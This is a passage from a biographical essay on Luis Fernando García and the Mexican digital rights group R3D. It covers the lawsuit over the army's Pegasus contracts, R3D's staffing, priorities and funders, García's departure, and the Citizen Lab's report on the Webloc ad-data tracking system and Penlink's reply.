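R3D took this evidence to INAI, the transparency institute, which rejected Sedena's answer and ordered it to release the contracts. García dated the order to 2022, but Aristegui Noticias' *Tribunal Colegiado confirma amparo que ordena a Defensa entregar contratos de Pegasus* (2026) dates it to January 2023. The following month, Sedena said it had found the contracts after all but would keep them secret for five years because the purchase served "to generate military intelligence".

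This change of position helped R3D because Sedena could no longer deny the contracts, and its reason for secrecy supported the claim that the monitoring service was for surveillance. García's argument proves that the army gave false answers about the purchase, but not that it used the service against any particular person. The contracts may not prove that either, though their technical annexes could confirm whether the product was Pegasus.

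When Sedena still refused to release them, R3D filed an amparo. In June 2024 a federal judge ruled in its favour because INAI's decisions were final and binding on the authorities. Sedena appealed, and in August 2026 a federal appeal court upheld the ruling and found that the ministry was long past the deadline. García had left R3D by then. His former colleague José Flores, speaking for the organisation, told El Universal that the court had also rejected Sedena's claim that it could not possibly release the information (Martínez, 2026, *Ratifican sentencia para desclasificar datos de software Pegasus*).

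The order covers only public versions of the contracts, and Sedena may try to remove the most important technical details from them. R3D says Sedena has not yet handed over even these versions.

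## Directing R3D and the move to the Citizen Lab

By 2020 R3D had eleven people, up from the two who started it. Ortega Barragán lists the executive director, a lawyer, two legal interns, two researchers, an advocacy officer, a communications director, a fundraiser, an administrator and someone who worked on strengthening the organisation. Most were between 25 and 33. The legal team was small for a group that kept suing federal authorities, so García, a lawyer himself, presumably did much of the legal work as well as running the office.

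García also recruited staff, including Agneris Sampieri, who was a law student volunteering at Article 19 when she met him at an event in 2014. A colleague of hers had already told García about her interests, and he invited her to hear about the project. At 26 she was R3D's legal officer. She told Ortega Barragán that new staff were rarely experts in digital rights when they arrived, and that training them took so much time that R3D looked for people who meant to stay.

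Co-founder Carlos Brito left after the September 2017 earthquake, which wrecked much of his home town, Jojutla, but he was still on R3D's board in 2020. The earthquake also damaged R3D's offices and forced it to move.

### Choosing what to work on

R3D's four fields are privacy, access, free expression and free knowledge. Its privacy work mainly concerns state interception of communications. On access, it campaigns for broadband that is good, affordable and secure enough for everyone to use. On free expression, it fights censorship in court and through campaigns. Free knowledge means material that people can easily obtain, adapt and share. By 2020 the staff had added narrower subjects such as facial recognition, artificial intelligence, online content moderation and online gender violence, which was Sampieri's area.

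With a staff of eleven, R3D could not cover all of this. Sampieri said the staff met roughly every six months to decide which projects were most urgent and would affect the most people, and which they would have to drop. When her interviewer asked about the bank Bancomer's demand for its customers' biometric data, Sampieri said that it angered R3D's staff too and that they had looked into it a little, but they had no time to make it a priority. A year later, R3D took on compulsory biometrics in the case of the mobile phone register, which would have affected almost everyone in the country.

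R3D chose lawsuits in a similar way. Sampieri explained that before suing, the staff considered the consequences of losing as well as winning. They might pursue a case they expected to lose if the ruling would still be useful, and they avoided cases where a ruling could do damage. The data retention case fits the first part of that policy, since R3D lost but the judges restricted access to the stored data.

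She also thought that legal victories meant little to the public unless someone explained them. She said that telling people R3D had won an amparo against the telecommunications regulator "tells them nothing". She left the explaining to the communications staff, who turned rulings and research into videos, graphics and hashtags.

### Google as funder and target

Ortega Barragán names four funders: Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation, Privacy International and Google. Some of the money was only for single projects, which makes it harder to plan and keep staff.

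Google is on the list, but R3D also criticises it. In October 2018 R3D reported that Google had hidden a security flaw in its social network, Google+, that affected almost half a million users. In Ortega Barragán's view, R3D has no permanent opponents. She gives the example of Google, which may be an adversary in one case, pay for a project in another, and ask R3D for advice in a third. She found the same pattern with phone companies. R3D graded them on how well they protected customers' data, and they sometimes asked it for training.

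Sampieri held a similar view of technology companies in general. She said that Twitter and Facebook were sometimes allies and sometimes not, and that R3D had to speak out when they did something wrong. She preferred to start with dialogue, then go to court or campaign publicly if that failed. She did not discuss what it means to take money from these companies.

The Google+ criticism is some evidence of independence, though it would be stronger if the dates of Google's funding were known. A funder's influence is also more likely to show in the subjects a group avoids than in what it publishes, and R3D had to leave out many subjects anyway because it lacked staff. The 2016 "right to be forgotten" case is harder to interpret. R3D's position suited Google, which would otherwise have had to remove search results, but R3D also had a strong free expression argument, and nothing suggests that Google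 paid for the lawsuit. Settling the question would require knowing how much Google gave, when, and for what, and Ortega Barragán's list of funders does not include those details.

### Allies in Mexico and abroad

R3D made up for its small size by working in coalitions. In 2015 it joined MéxicoLeaks, a platform for leaking documents to journalists. The other members included Animal Político, Aristegui Noticias and Proceso, the three outlets that worked with R3D on the army spyware investigation in 2022. R3D also took part in Verificado19S, which checked information after the 2017 earthquake, and in Salvemos Internet, a net neutrality campaign with dozens of members. R3D and the feminist group Luchadoras contributed to a report on online violence against women.

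These alliances gave R3D knowledge as well as signatures. Some of its staff also worked for other organisations, such as Creative Commons, and Ortega Barragán found that the groups shared skills and people. A coalition can cover subjects that one member does not know well, but working in one also makes it hard to tell how much R3D, let alone García, contributed to a joint campaign.

Sampieri called the Electronic Frontier Foundation "the grandmother" of digital rights organisations and said that it had influenced R3D. She gave the same title to European Digital Rights, though R3D had not always agreed with the group. Most of the foreign partners she named were Latin American: Karisma in Colombia, Hiperderecho in Peru, InternetLab in Brazil and the Association for Civil Rights in Argentina. OONI's *Red en Defensa de los Derechos Digitales (R3D)* lists R3D as a partner of OONI, a project that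 measures internet censorship.

No primary source cited here confirms an award to García or to R3D.

### García on biometrics and online platforms

In his last months as director of R3D, García spoke most clearly about biometrics when he criticized a security bill. Cerdeira (2025), in *Reforma de seguridad, vigilancia masiva de la población*, reported his view that the bill was essentially a law for the mass surveillance of the population. He objected that it would bring together all the government's databases, including the biometric ones, and called this the consolidation of a police state.

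The short report does not mention facial recognition, but a pooled database could support it. Facial recognition can identify a stranger only by comparing their face with a collection of known faces, which the database could supply. Whether "police state" is a fair description depends on who could search the database and whether they would need a judge's approval.

Less evidence is available of García's views on artificial intelligence. In January 2025 he reposted a journalist's thread about the Chinese company DeepSeek, but a repost is weak evidence of what he thinks. R3D has since sent the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights a contribution on AI and free expression, and has set up SequIA, a collection of public information on the environmental effects of data centres. Both came after he left, so they are not evidence of his views.

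García (2025) argued on the social network Bluesky that, in dealing with TikTok, the United States government cared about who owned a powerful tool for surveillance and censorship. He wrote that the American ban had never been about privacy, and that restoring the app was not about free speech. On 17 January he wrote that every authoritarian was learning that a state could shut down an app on national security grounds without any analysis of free expression. That was an exaggeration, because the US Supreme Court did consider free speech when it upheld the ban that day. His worry that other governments would copy the national security argument does not depend on the exaggeration.

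A few days later he mocked European proposals to defend democracy by ending online anonymity and encryption. His point was the one R3D had made about Mexican laws for a decade, that a power created to protect the public can also be used against it.

### Leaving R3D

R3D's staff had thought about García's departure long before it happened. In 2020, Sampieri said she wanted the organisation to grow and become autonomous, so that it could carry on just as well if García retired. Brito told Ortega Barragán that he had wanted an institution that would not need its founders. R3D risked depending too heavily on García because it was small and he was its director, a co-founder, a lawyer and its best-known voice.

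On 15 April 2025, R3D announced that García would step down as executive director on 1 May, after what it described as long reflection and collective planning. In a post the same day, García wrote that he was leaving after eleven years with "enormous satisfaction and pride", but he gave no reason for the decision. Eleven years earlier was 2014, which supports Brito's founding date.

R3D's board was to run the process of choosing his successor. None of the sources cited here names the person it chose. The organisation has continued without him. It won the appeal over the army's Pegasus contracts in August 2026 and still arranges its website under the same four fields.

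### The Webloc report

García is now a senior researcher at the Citizen Lab, which had worked with R3D on the Pegasus cases. His profile there lists one publication, *Uncovering Webloc*, a study of a commercial tracking system published on 9 April 2026. He is the third of its five authors, alongside Wolfie Christl, Astrid Perry, Siena Anstis and Ron Deibert, the Lab's director. The title page does not list individual contributions, so the findings should be credited to all five.

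Webloc uses data that companies already collect through ordinary apps, so unlike Pegasus, it does not have to break into a phone. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies introduced Webloc in 2020 and merged with the American company Penlink in 2023. Penlink now sells the system.

The tracking relies on the advertising ID, a code that identifies a phone to advertisers. The code contains no name, but different apps on a phone share the same code, so anyone who collects enough records containing it can track the phone's movements. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) describes two ways to collect these records.

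One is through advertising auctions. When an app or website shows an advertisement, companies bid for the space in an auction that lasts less than a second. To help them decide what to bid, the system sends information about the user to dozens or even hundreds of firms. A surveillance company can take part in the auction to collect the information, or buy it from a data broker. These auctions send out the average European's data a few hundred times a day.

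The other way is through software from outside companies that app makers build into their apps, for example to show advertisements or study how people use the app. This software may be able to access everything the app can. Apple and, to a lesser extent, Google have made it harder for apps to get a phone's location, so data collectors concentrate on weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps, which have a reason to ask for it.

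Suppose a police commander wants to know which officer has been talking to a newspaper. He can use Webloc to draw one boundary around the police station and another around the newspaper's office, then search for phones that were inside both during the past month. If the search returns four advertising IDs, he can check where each phone is at night and compare the addresses with his staff list. He doesn't need a name from the advertising company or a call record from the phone company.

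A sales document for El Salvador's police recommended much the same method. It said analysts could safely infer a person's home and workplace from a map of where the phone was by day and by night, and suggested sending "ground forces" to places linked to a suspect. The names of Wi-Fi networks could also help, since some contain a surname. Police in Tucson, Arizona, described in an internal report how they had used Webloc to find the apartment and workplace of a man and his romantic partner.

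According to the El Salvador document, from 2021, the system included 500 million phones and other devices. A screenshot in the document shows a man in Abu Dhabi with 141 apps on his phone. Over five days, the system received 81 sets of GPS coordinates for him and located him another 110 times from nearby Wi-Fi. According to a 2023 document from an American contract, customers could search three years of past data.

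The 500 million figure deserves some caution because sellers have an interest in making a product look powerful. A more recent document about a purchase by the American immigration agency ICE also refers to hundreds of millions of devices, which makes the general scale believable. The Citizen Lab acknowledges that much advertising data is inaccurate, especially on location, but argues that this does not matter for following a particular person as long as their phone is in the data. That seems right for finding out where someone lives, because a few wrong locations will not hide the address where the phone is every night. The argument is less convincing for a search like the commander's, in which one wrong location could put an innocent officer on the list.

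### Customers and the Mexican connection

In their most important new finding, the researchers, working with the Hungarian journalist Szabolcs Panyi, reported that Hungary's domestic intelligence service had used Webloc since at least 2022 and was still using it. They called this the first confirmed use of such technology in Europe. Panyi relied on documents and anonymous sources, and the Lab checked only some of the documents itself. El Salvador's National Civil Police had bought the system in 2021. American customers included ICE, the military, and police departments from Los Angeles to the small Californian city of Elk Grove.

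The researchers also sent 96 freedom of information requests to authorities in 14 European countries and to six European Union bodies. Many refused or did not reply. Europol, the EU's police agency, confirmed that it held information about Webloc but would not release it. In Britain, five police forces said they held none, and 39 would neither confirm nor deny holding any. Such answers leave the public unable to find out whether a force uses Webloc, a problem García knew from the Mexican army's replies about Pegasus.

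Mexico comes up several times in the report, though not as a confirmed customer. EyeTech Solutions, which resold Webloc to El Salvador's police, was a Mexican company. Cobwebs listed an office in Mexico in 2021, and the researchers found servers there that they attribute to its products. Also in 2021, Facebook's owner, Meta, said it had identified Cobwebs customers in Mexico and had often seen them target activists, opposition politicians and officials. Cobwebs called Meta's report false. Meta was describing fake accounts and deception on social media, which is not what Webloc does, and a server's location does not show who uses it. The researchers concluded only that possible Mexican purchases of Webloc were worth investigating further.

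If a Mexican agency did buy Webloc, the safeguards from the 2016 retention case might be of little use, because they cover records held by phone companies. The agency would be getting similar information about people's movements from a different industry, which the judges in 2016 had no reason to consider.

### Penlink's reply

On 3 April, six days before publication, Citizen Lab (2026) sent Penlink its main findings and asked where the data came from, how many devices it covered, which customers used the system and what legal basis the company had for handling Europeans' data. Penlink had until 8 April to answer.

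Penlink replied that Webloc contains only location data tied to device identifiers, not information on age, gender, parenthood, interests or websites visited. The documents from 2021 had shown a profile of a Hungarian man aged 18 to 24 that included his interest in basketball and luxury goods. Penlink may have removed such details since then, but the researchers could not verify this and pointed to a 2025 Penlink document that advertised "demographic insights". Either way, the method for identifying people needs only a record of where each phone has been, which Penlink confirmed that Webloc contains.

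The company also said that its suppliers obtain users' consent and filter out sensitive locations, as American regulators require. Someone who lets a weather app use their location for a forecast is unlikely to realise that the police may later search the same data. Removing visits to places such as clinics would protect people better than consent does, but their homes would still identify them.

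Penlink added that its customers use its tools to find kidnapped children and to combat trafficking and terrorism. Mexican officials defended data retention and the phone register on similar grounds. These purposes are serious, and a quick search may sometimes save a life. But Webloc collects everyone's movements before anyone is suspected of anything, and a customer may be able to search them without a warrant.

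Finally, Penlink complained that the report described products that no longer exist, without saying which. The researchers had examined Trapdoor, a Cobwebs product for making fake web pages and sending people deceptive links similar to those Pegasus operators sent to Mexican journalists in 2015 and 2016. They believed it could help a customer install spyware but could not install it by itself. They found no customers and did not know whether Penlink still sold it, so the complaint may be justified about Trapdoor. But Trapdoor login pages were still online in 2026, on servers in Kenya and Indonesia.

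García's other recorded activity at the Lab is closer to his work in Mexico. According to Citizen Lab's news page on advertising intelligence, he took part in a regional discussion hosted by four Argentine organisations, including the human rights group CELS and the digital rights foundation Vía Libre.
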